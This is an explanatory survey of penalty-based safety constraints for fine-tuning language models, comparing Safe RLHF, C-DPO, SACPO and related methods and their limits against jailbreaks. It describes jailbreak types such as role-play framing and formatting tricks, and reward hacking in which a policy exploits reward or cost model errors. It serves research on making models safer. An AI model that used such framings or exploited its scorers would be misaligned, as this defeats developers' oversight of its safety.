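# Penalty-based safety constraints in language model fine-tuning and their robustness to jailbreak prompts

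## Language model fine-tuning, safety limits and jailbreak prompts

Penalty-based safety constraints are methods for fine-tuning language models in which the developer rewards the model for helpfulness and subtracts a penalty when its responses score too high on harm. The methods differ mainly in whether the size of the penalty is fixed beforehand or adjusted during training. Some researchers who developed these methods claim that the trained models also resist jailbreak prompts, which people write to get a harmful response from a model that would otherwise refuse. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of how the training works and exactly what the limit on harm covers.

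### Fine-tuning on examples and on preferences

A language model is first trained to predict text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a newly pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" Instead of answering, the model may extend the pattern by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, training maximises the average of log π(y|x) over the collected pairs. Developers then use two copies of the resulting model. They continue training one, which researchers call the policy, π, and keep the other frozen as the reference model, π_ref.

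A model that learns only by copying examples sees what to imitate, but nothing in the data marks one response as better than another or any response as bad. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that information. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. By Lambert's account, the recipe took about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for learning what people prefer and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Training recipes have since gained many more stages, and RLHF is now one of several.

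People express their preferences by comparison. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of response 1 beating response 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

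Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The reward model is a language model with an extra output that gives the score r for any prompt and response. It is trained to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the annotators' choices. A pair adds 0.31 to this loss if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

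The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and the scores have no natural zero. This hardly matters for a reward, but a limit on a harm score, such as "at most zero", is meaningless until something defines where zero is.

In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The objective is

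maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E is the average over training prompts and the policy's responses to them, and R is the reward model's score. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Developers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). If the policy gives a response a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.002, the difference for that response is log 100, or about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the response needs nearly half a point of extra reward to offset the penalty.

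The KL term is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and an optimiser will exploit the errors in that approximation. Lambert mentions policies that learned to write long, confident answers that were no more useful, or to repeat rare words that happened to raise the score. He also reproduces an experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half, built a reward model from each half and trained the policy against one of them. After roughly 150,000 samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. A larger β keeps the policy nearer its starting point, which makes it less able to exploit the reward model's errors. Most RLHF implementations still use a penalty of this kind in 2026.

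### Why one score for help and harm is awkward

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a refusal is safe but usually unhelpful. A single score handles this conflict badly. Suppose each quality is scored from 0 to 10 and the reward model learns their sum. A flat refusal of a dangerous request scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, while a complete and dangerous answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. A flat refusal to give a bread recipe also scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness. All three responses total 10, so training does not favor any of them over the others.

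Training for both helpfulness and harmlessness works up to a point. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote that the two goals "often stand in opposition" and collected separate comparisons for each. Assistants trained on the helpfulness data alone were far easier to provoke into harmful responses than assistants trained on both. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, again used both kinds of model, with the combined one as a baseline for a newer method.

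More recently, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the trade-off in mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data by training 54 reward models from six small language models. Some were trained only on helpfulness comparisons, some only on harmlessness comparisons, and some on both. The models trained only on harmlessness comparisons largely favored refusals, even when the prompt was harmless. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes both harmless prompts with alarming words and harmful prompts, they made the right choice for 98.7% of the prompts that should be refused but only 5.8% of those that should be answered.

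The reward models trained on both goals often did worse than the specialists. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These percentages probably overstate the loss from mixing the goals, because some of the specialists' correct answers may have been luck. At least one of two random guessers would be right on about three quarters of paired comparisons. The models were also built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are tiny by current standards. Still, the result is consistent with the arithmetic above and is a reason to score helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

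### The constrained problem

With two scores, the developer can treat them differently: push helpfulness as high as it will go, and merely keep harm under a limit. A cost model C, trained like the reward model but on judgements of harm, scores how harmful each response is. The problem becomes

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where d is the safety threshold. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, state the common version of the problem in this form with d at zero.

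Dai and colleagues started with a stricter constraint that limited the cost of every response to every prompt. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee safety for all possible responses. (Their d has the opposite sign, so they require the average cost plus d to be at most zero.) Their annotators compared responses and also labeled each one safe or harmful, so that the cost model could use zero as the boundary, with negative costs meaning safe. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dropped the comparisons and trained a classifier whose cost runs from 0 to 1, so a threshold from one paper cannot be used in the other.

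Gradient-based training needs a single objective to maximize, so the safety limit has to be added to it as a penalty. J_R denotes the expected reward minus the KL term, and J_C denotes the expected cost. The literature describes three main ways to add the penalty.

With a linear penalty and an adjustable multiplier λ, training maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), where J_R is the average reward, J_C is the average cost and d is the cost limit. Training raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below.

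A linear penalty with a fixed weight maximises J_R − κ(J_C − d), with κ chosen in advance.

A rectified penalty maximises J_R − κ · max(J_C − d, 0), which subtracts nothing until the average cost passes d.

Dai and colleagues use the adjustable multiplier, with the fixed linear weight, which they call reward shaping, as a baseline. Pandit and colleagues use the rectified penalty and write its weight as λ, although the weight stays fixed during training. Peng and colleagues rectify the cost of each response before averaging and use an adjustable multiplier.

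With a fixed linear weight κ, the choice of threshold d does not change the resulting model, and κ alone determines how much harm remains. This is because κd is a constant, and adding a constant to the objective does not change which policy is best.

Some invented numbers make the difference visible. Take three candidate policies and a threshold of zero.

| Policy | J_R | J_C | Linear, κ = 2 | Rectified, κ = 2 | Rectified, κ = 0.5 |
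|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | −1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 | −0.2 | 6.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Reckless | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |

The moderate policy solves the constrained problem because it is the most helpful policy within the limit. Under the linear penalty, the cautious policy scores highest, since lowering cost still improves the score after the limit has been met. Under the rectified penalty, the moderate policy scores highest when κ is 2, but the reckless one does when κ is 0.5, because it gains a full point of reward for half a point of penalty. A rectified penalty therefore enforces the threshold only if its weight is large enough, and the weight needed depends on how much reward a violation can add.

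### Prompts, judges and refusals

An *ordinary prompt* is a request written without trying to get around the model's safety training. Harmful requests count if they are stated plainly, as do harmless ones like "What is the capital of France?", because the term refers only to how the request is worded.

A *jailbreak prompt* is meant to get a response that the model would otherwise refuse. It may present the request as part of a role-play or a story. For example, if a bookshop's AI assistant has been told not to give away endings, a customer might ask it to play a character who has just finished the novel and is telling a friend about it.

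Papers differ on what counts as a jailbreak prompt. Pandit and colleagues describe jailbreak prompts as disguised harmful requests, yet one of their examples is an undisguised one-line request about money laundering. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025), who steer a model's internal activations as it responds without changing its weights, count the plain "direct request" among their nine attack methods. Results on "jailbreaks" can thus include prompts that are ordinary in the sense used here.

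The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. In the bookshop example, if the customer wants the endings of 200 novels and gets 30 through role-play, the rate is 15%. The rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker had per request.

A *judge*, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides which responses count towards an attack success rate, so its errors carry over into that rate. Judges disagree, sometimes about very mild material. Pandit and colleagues show a reply telling a novelist that it isn't realistic to pick a lock without a lockpick and that it would be better to call a locksmith. Their annotators labelled it safe. The cost model from *Safe RLHF* gave it 0.80, on the unsafe side, and their own cost model gave it 0.05.

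*Over-refusal* is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it contains an alarming word. Lambert gives the example of a user who asks how to kill (stop) a Linux process and gets a lecture on the ethics of harming living beings. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate is a good sign only if there is also evidence that the model still answers the requests it should.

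### Whose prompts the limit covers

Every average in the constrained problem is taken over the training prompts, whose distribution is D. The constraint requires the policy's responses to prompts from D to have an average cost of at most d. The KL term is averaged over the same prompts, so the two provide little information about the policy's costs or drift on other prompts.

An attacker searches for prompts with a high cost rather than drawing them from D, and can keep searching. Adding a few jailbreak prompts to the training set does not solve this problem. If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak with a cost of 5 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average cost is −0.994, well below a threshold of zero, even though every jailbreak succeeds.

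Such training may still work against jailbreaks, since a model that has learned to refuse a plain request may well recognise the same request in disguise. Developers can also widen D, the set of training prompts. From their second round of training onwards, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the current model, then added the prompts that exposed new weaknesses to the next round's training set. But the constraint does not guarantee safety on prompts outside D, so every method here has to be tested against prompts chosen to defeat it. Pandit and colleagues use the word "certifiable" in their title, but concede in their conclusion that their models may not be safe as jailbreak prompts evolve.

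## Safe RLHF and the adjustable multiplier

Later work on penalty-based constraints takes Safe RLHF as its baseline. Dai and colleagues at Peking University released the method in October 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It enforces its limit on average cost with the adjustable multiplier λ.

### Separate labels and a cost with a zero

Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The annotators then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

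Annotators agreed with one another more often when Dai and colleagues asked them to judge helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when asked for a single overall preference. The researchers also checked a tenth of the work themselves and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Two people choosing between two responses at random would agree half the time, so even the separate judgements, with agreement of about two thirds, contain a lot of noise.

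The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. The cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together. For a pair in which annotators judged one response more harmful than the other, its loss is

−log σ(C_more − C_less) − log σ(s_more · C_more) − log σ(s_less · C_less),

where C is the cost the model gives each response and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The ranking term, which contains C_more − C_less, pushes the two costs apart in the right order. The two label terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

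The label terms have the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula. Dai and colleagues imagine a borderline response, exactly between safe and unsafe, and fix its cost at zero. The probability that a response with cost C is more harmful than the borderline one is then σ(C − 0), or σ(C). Each safety label therefore works as one more comparison, between the labeled response and the imagined one.

Suppose the cost model gives 2 to a response labelled unsafe and −1 to a response labelled safe. The ranking term adds 0.05 to the loss and the label terms add 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If both costs are raised by 5, the ranking term stays at 0.05 because the difference between them is the same, but the safe response now has a cost of 4 and its label term rises to 4.02. The label terms therefore fix the zero point of the cost scale, which a safety threshold needs and ordinary preference scores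 lack.

When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the first round's comparisons alone, it ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly but got only 55.4% of the safety labels right, little better than chance. With the label terms, the first-round cost model reached 74.47% and 95.62%. They also tried using the raw output of a safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, which improved harmlessness much less than the full cost model did. One plausible reason is that both responses were harmful in 44% of first-round pairs. The ranking term still gives the policy information about which of two harmful responses is worse, whereas a classifier provides none directly.

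### One training step

In each step, the policy generates two responses to each prompt in a batch. The reward model and the cost model score the finished responses, so both scores are applied only at the last token (a token is a word or part of one). The KL penalty is applied at every token.

Training then estimates two advantages for each token to work out which tokens deserve credit or blame. The reward advantage, A_R, measures how much higher the expected reward is after that token than it usually is under the policy. The cost advantage, A_C, measures the same for cost, so a high A_C means the token led towards a more harmful response than usual.

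Dai and colleagues turn the two sets of advantages into two losses, L_R and L_C, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. They combine the losses as

L = (L_R − λ · L_C) / (1 + λ).

PPO's losses have a minus sign, so reducing L raises reward and lowers cost. Ignoring PPO's limits on each change, training makes a token more likely when (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ) is positive and less likely when it is negative. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the safe reinforcement learning library Safe Policy Optimization, gives the same expression in code.

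If λ is 1, a token with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1.5 has a combined advantage of (2 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.25, so training makes it more likely despite the added harm. If λ is 3, the combined advantage falls to (2 − 4.5) / 4 = −0.625, and training makes the token less likely.

Dividing by 1 + λ gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so the weights always add up to one. At λ = 9, they are 10% and 90%. Without the division, a large λ would make the whole update large, much as raising the learning rate would.

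This rebalancing does not change the weight of the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward and add it to the cost, so it appears 1 + λ times before the division and once after it. Its weight stays at β while the weight on reward shrinks, so a high λ also strengthens the pull toward the reference model relative to the reward. The October 2023 version of the paper puts β/2 on each side instead of β, which halves the KL penalty. Both published versions list β as 0.1, so a researcher who rebuilds the method from the text could use either strength.

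The policy update also includes some supervised fine-tuning on the examples used to train the starting model to follow instructions. Safe RLHF then updates λ.

### Following the multiplier by hand

With J_C for the average cost and d for the safety threshold, the rule in the paper's appendix is

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · (J_C − d).

Here α is the multiplier's learning rate. The algorithm estimates J_C with a moving average of recent cost scores, since a single batch would be too noisy. Taking exponentials gives the equivalent form λ_new = λ_old · exp(α · λ_old · (J_C − d)).

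As a hypothetical example, suppose d is 0, α is 0.1 and λ starts at 1. The average cost is 2 at first and falls during training.

| Step | Average cost J_C | λ before | α · λ · (J_C − d) | λ after | Weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 1.38 | 58% |
| 3 | −1 | 1.38 | −0.14 | 1.20 | 55% |
| 4 | −3 | 1.20 | −0.36 | 0.84 | 46% |

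In the second step the cost has halved, but λ keeps rising because the average cost is still above the threshold of zero. λ falls only once the average drops below that threshold. By the fourth step the policy is well within the limit, and reward again has more weight than cost.

Because the rule updates the logarithm of λ, λ always stays positive and the penalty never disappears completely. Each change is also proportionally larger when λ is larger. If the average cost stayed at 2, λ would rise from 1 to 1.22, 1.56, 2.13, 3.26 and 6.26 in five steps. If λ started at 0.1, the first step would raise it by only 2%. A multiplier that has shrunk during a long safe period is therefore slow to recover if the policy starts producing harmful responses.

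The learning rates in the actual experiment were lower, at 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 in the next two. The threshold also changed from 0 to −3. With a threshold of −3, the average response must be clearly safe, which leaves some margin because individual responses can be harmful even when the average looks acceptable.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, derived from Meta's first LLaMA. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses, often to the same prompt. They then ran three rounds of data collection and training, which produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference, so the KL penalty limited the drift within a round but not the total drift from Alpaca.

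Most of the prompts came from public collections of safety-related questions. Researchers wrote others, labeled red-team prompts in the table, to attack the current model before the second and third rounds. The policy was trained on the same prompts used to generate the annotated responses.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
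| Safety prompts, already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts, not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Response pairs | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with two harmful responses | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |
| Cost model: pairs ranked correctly | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model: safety labels correct | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

The cost model's accuracy on safety labels fell by about ten points after the first round. The later figures are hard to interpret because harmful responses had become rare, making up only 11.5% of the responses in the third round's pairs (counting a response once for every pair it appears in). If the test data had the same mix, a cost model that labelled every response safe would have scored 88.5%, slightly more than the actual model. Dai and colleagues do not report separate error rates for harmful responses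 labelled safe and safe responses labelled harmful. They also trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds, for use in evaluation. It ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly and gave 85.83% of responses the correct safety label.

For the final evaluation, the researchers used prompts for each of the 14 harm categories, public prompts kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

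Human annotators and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The human ratings showed Beaver-v3 gaining 364 points over Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness, while GPT-4's ratings showed gains of 245 and 268. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 238 points means winning about 80% of comparisons, and a lead of 364 means winning about 89%. Humans and GPT-4 both found the model more helpful and more harmless, but humans saw a larger gain in helpfulness and GPT-4 saw a larger gain in harmlessness.

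Polite, well-explained refusals could account for part of the gain in helpfulness. The evaluation prompts mostly concern safety, and Dai and colleagues do not report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

The project was expensive for a model of this size. Annotation cost about $70,000 and computing equipment about $120,000. Each round of training took 10 to 20 hours on a server with eight GPUs, while collecting and checking the labels took about three weeks.

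### Against fixed weights

To find out whether adjusting λ helps, Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed linear penalty, using weights κ of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Training put too little emphasis on harm at the two lowest weights and on helpfulness at the three highest. The models trained with κ = 1 and κ = 2 improved on both but still did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's comparisons with Alpaca-7B.

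This is reasonable evidence that the multiplier reached a good balance, but weaker evidence that the balance has to keep changing. If λ settles at 1.4, training from then on has the same objective as with a fixed weight of 1.4, so a fixed weight near that value should perform similarly unless what happened earlier in training matters. None of the seven fixed weights lies between 1 and 2, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether the gap comes from the method, the choice of weights or luck.

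The clearer advantage is practical, since a developer can choose a limit on cost and let training set the weight, instead of training seven models to find a weight that keeps the cost acceptable. Some tuning remains, though. The researchers changed the threshold and the multiplier's learning rate after the first round, and they changed the starting value of λ in the second. They also compared checkpoints within each run and chose one that had been trained enough but had not started to exploit the reward and cost models.

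### Attacks that the evaluation left out

The red-team prompts make Safe RLHF's evaluation harder than a test with only plain questions. Dai and colleagues sort the successful attacks into four kinds. In the first, the model refused but still gave harmful details. In the other three, it accepted a role or an imagined setting, argued for the benefits of something harmful, or followed a formatting instruction that carried a harmful request. These three are recognisable types of jailbreak.

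But the researchers aimed these prompts at earlier models. Those from before the second round had fooled Beaver-v1, and those from before the third had fooled Beaver-v2. The researchers then trained Beaver-v3 on prompts from the same collection. The paper gives examples of Beaver-v3 refusing prompts that had fooled its predecessors, as one would hope after such training, but it includes no new round of attacks on Beaver-v3 itself.

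The 2.45% therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker who adapts would succeed. Nobody in the study used Beaver-v3's responses to search for new prompts, either by hand or with an automated attack, and the paper sets no budget of attempts per request. It also doesn't report a separate harmful-response rate for the red-team prompts, so even the result for old attacks can't be separated from the average. All the conversations had a single turn, so the study didn't test attacks that build up over several messages. Safe RLHF may well have made such attacks harder, but this experiment didn't measure by how much.

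### The PKU-SafeRLHF data

The Peking University group later published a larger dataset, which *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes as a sibling of the Safe RLHF project. Despite the similar name, this isn't the data that trained the Beaver models. It contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 labelled responses and 166,800 preference judgements. Some judgements rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately and others give one overall preference, so researchers can compare training on each kind.

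Language models wrote most of the prompts. An Alpaca-style model based on Llama 3 70B wrote 63.6%, and an uncensored version of WizardLM wrote 14.0%. The researchers gave the prompt-writing model safety guidelines and examples for each type of harm and asked for prompts at several levels of severity. Three smaller Alpaca-style models, based on successive generations of Llama, wrote the responses. Writing prompts by category covers a broad range of harmful subjects, but it doesn't search for the weaknesses of a particular model.

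People and AI systems labelled the responses together, using 19 categories of harm instead of 14 and grading unsafe responses as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is brief and can be put right without outside help, moderate harm usually breaks the law, and severe harm affects whole groups for a long time. Safe RLHF's cost loss uses the safe-or-unsafe label but not the severity grade, so severe and minor responses get the same label term, and any difference in their costs must come from the ranking term.

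Ji and colleagues used the data to repeat the comparison between separate and overall preferences. Safe RLHF with separate preferences beat the starting models on harmlessness in 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5% of comparisons for the three generations of Alpaca. The figures for ordinary RLHF with overall preferences were 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8%. The advantage of Safe RLHF was less than half a point for the oldest model and between five and six points for the newer two. The paper's printed formula for training the cost model contains only the label terms, although the text describes them as an addition to the ranking loss.

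### How later researchers use the method and its scorers

The Beaver results come from small models trained in 2023, so Beaver-v3's rate of harmful responses is weak evidence about a model that a developer would release in 2026. Researchers still use the method, the data and the scoring models, partly because the group released its code and trained checkpoints.

Safe RLHF remains a respectable baseline. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), it beat the starting model in 79.4% of comparisons on helpfulness and 76.5% on harmlessness. PPO without a cost model scored 72.5% and 60.7%, and the paper's new method scored 80.7% and 82.1%. Safe RLHF and the new method had almost the same average cost (−2.97 and −3.03), even though their harmlessness win rates differed by more than five points. Two models can evidently meet the same limit on average cost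 and still differ in direct comparisons.

The setup labelled "Safe RLHF" also varies between papers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the released code and the original hyper-parameters but sets the threshold at −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model, which needed a looser limit because of its starting point. If zero still separates safe from unsafe, a threshold of 0.8 lets the average response fall on the unsafe side. A poor result for that baseline could be due to the loose limit as much as the method.

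Other researchers use the reward and cost models to score new methods. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) uses the Beaver models as its main automated judge, on the grounds that they are cheap to run and, unlike a commercial model, cannot change without notice. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the Beaver-v1 reward model unchanged, along with a 10,000-item version of the PKU-SafeRLHF data.

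Using the same scorer makes results easier to compare, but it also carries over the limits of the scorer's training data. Dai and colleagues trained their reward and cost models on texts of at most 512 tokens. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses the group's unified models to score responses of up to 2,048 tokens, so some responses may be much longer than the texts the scorers were trained on. The paper also adds a second check, with GPT-5.1 replacing the original GPT-4 judge.

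A second check matters most when the same model both guides training and scores the results. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) uses the Beaver-v1 reward and cost models for both. A better score could mean that the responses are safer, or that the policy has learned to produce unsafe responses that the cost model scores as safe.

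## Setting the multiplier without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF adjusts λ in small steps while PPO trains the policy. But with the KL term, the best policy for any fixed λ has an exact formula, so the search over all possible policies becomes a search for one number, λ. Since 2024, several groups have used this to replace reinforcement learning with simpler training, and one group does not change the policy's weights.

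### From a search over policies to a search over λ

Take a single prompt x and combine the two scores into S(x, y) = R(x, y) − λC(x, y). With λ fixed, training maximises the average of S minus the KL penalty. Now define a policy that reweights the reference model:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(S(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(S(x, y)/β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives S = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

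E[S] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π_λ.

If λ is chosen so that the average cost J_C under π_λ is exactly d, then π_λ solves the constrained problem. This policy maximizes J_R − λ(J_C − d), and its penalty term is zero, so the maximum equals its J_R. Any other policy with a cost of at most d has a penalty term of zero or less, so its J_R can't exceed that maximum.

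The right λ is also the lowest point of a function of one variable, which mathematicians call the dual:

g(λ) = β · E[log Z(x)] + λd.

The slope of the dual function is the cost limit d minus the average cost under π_λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that this slope never falls as λ rises, so the average cost never rises. A developer can therefore find the right λ by binary search. If the average cost is already within the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed. The argument assumes that some policy has an average cost strictly below d.

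Here is an invented example with three possible responses, β at 1 and d at 0.

| Response | Reward | Cost | Reference model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.53 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | 20% | 4% | 18% | 35% |
| Careful answer | 1 | −1 | 30% | 17% | 43% | 53% |
| Harmful answer | 2 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 39% | 12% |
| Average cost | | | 0.30 | 1.31 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

Without a penalty, the harmful answer becomes more likely than in the reference model. At λ = 0.53 the average cost is almost exactly at the limit, although the policy still gives the harmful answer 39% of the time.

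### Training on comparisons

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because there are far too many possible responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt. With λ at zero, the formula above gives R = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between their rewards. The developer can then train the policy directly on annotators' choices by minimising

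−log σ(β log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)]),

where y₁ is the response that the annotator preferred. This needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to write responses during training.

A constrained version needs comparisons based on R − λC, but annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) generates the missing comparisons with a reward model and a cost model. Its method, C-DPO, scores each response in a pair as its reward minus λ times its cost, then draws a winner at random, with the first response winning with Bradley-Terry probability σ(S₁ − S₂). Suppose one response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.4 the more helpful response wins 69% of the time, but at λ = 1 the safer one wins 73% of the time.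 DPO trains the policy on these labels. The developer then estimates the policy's average cost, adjusts λ, relabels the pairs and trains again.

Liu and colleagues tested C-DPO on Llama-2-7B with a threshold of zero. They took 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset of safety-related questions and answers, and scored five responses to each.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
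| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

C-DPO with λ = 0.4 meets the limit and keeps about two thirds of the reward that unconstrained DPO achieved. The comparison with Beaver-v1 is less direct because Beaver-v1 started from the older Alpaca-7B. The costs also varied widely, with Liu and colleagues reporting a spread of 16.70 around the average of −0.58. If the costs were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of the responses would have a cost above zero.

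### One goal at a time

The exponential in the formula splits into two factors:

π_λ ∝ π_ref · exp(R/β) · exp(−λC/β).

The first two terms on the right describe a policy trained for reward alone. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses this to split training into two steps. Its method, SACPO, first trains a helpful policy π_R, then trains for safety with π_R as the new reference model and a KL weight of β/λ. With β at 0.1 and λ at 4, that weight is 0.025, so the policy can move further from its reference.

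The two steps can use different data and algorithms. Besides DPO, Wachi and colleagues tried Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. KTO worked well for helpfulness but did much worse than DPO in the safety step, and they don't know why. The order of the steps makes no difference in theory and usually made little in their experiments, although the two orders gave noticeably different results at the lowest KL weight.

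SACPO has no rule for finding λ, so the researchers tried a range of values. They avoided updating it during training because estimates of a language model's safety are noisy and every change requires more training. Their variant P-SACPO trains one policy with λ deliberately set too high, then averages its weights with those of the helpful policy. Changing the proportions gives a new balance between helpfulness and safety without further training. The averaged models did well in the experiments, although the formula doesn't imply that averaged weights match the best policy at some intermediate λ.

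Wachi and colleagues started from the same Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF and used more than 30,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF data. They measured helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 red-team prompts from the Safe RLHF study. The split matters because in early experiments that used risky prompts for both measurements, GPT-4 rated safe models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were. On the separate sets, GPT-4 rated SACPO models above the Beaver models on both measures. SACPO's two steps took about an hour each on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, while each round of Safe RLHF took 10 to 20 hours on eight GPUs.

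### Learning λ and keeping it steady

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) add a rule for updating λ. They train a helpful policy with DPO, then train another policy on harmfulness comparisons, using the helpful one to supply the missing reward information. The π_ref terms in their loss cancel, so with λ fixed, the loss is the same as in SACPO's safety step with DPO. If the two methods give different results at the same λ, the cause must be something other than the loss, such as the learning rate or the initial weights.

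In the full algorithm, annotators label the current policy's responses safe or unsafe, and the share of unsafe labels gives an estimate of the cost. If 27% of annotators call a response unsafe, its estimated cost is log(0.27/0.73), or about −1. The algorithm then moves λ in proportion to the average cost and trains the policy again.

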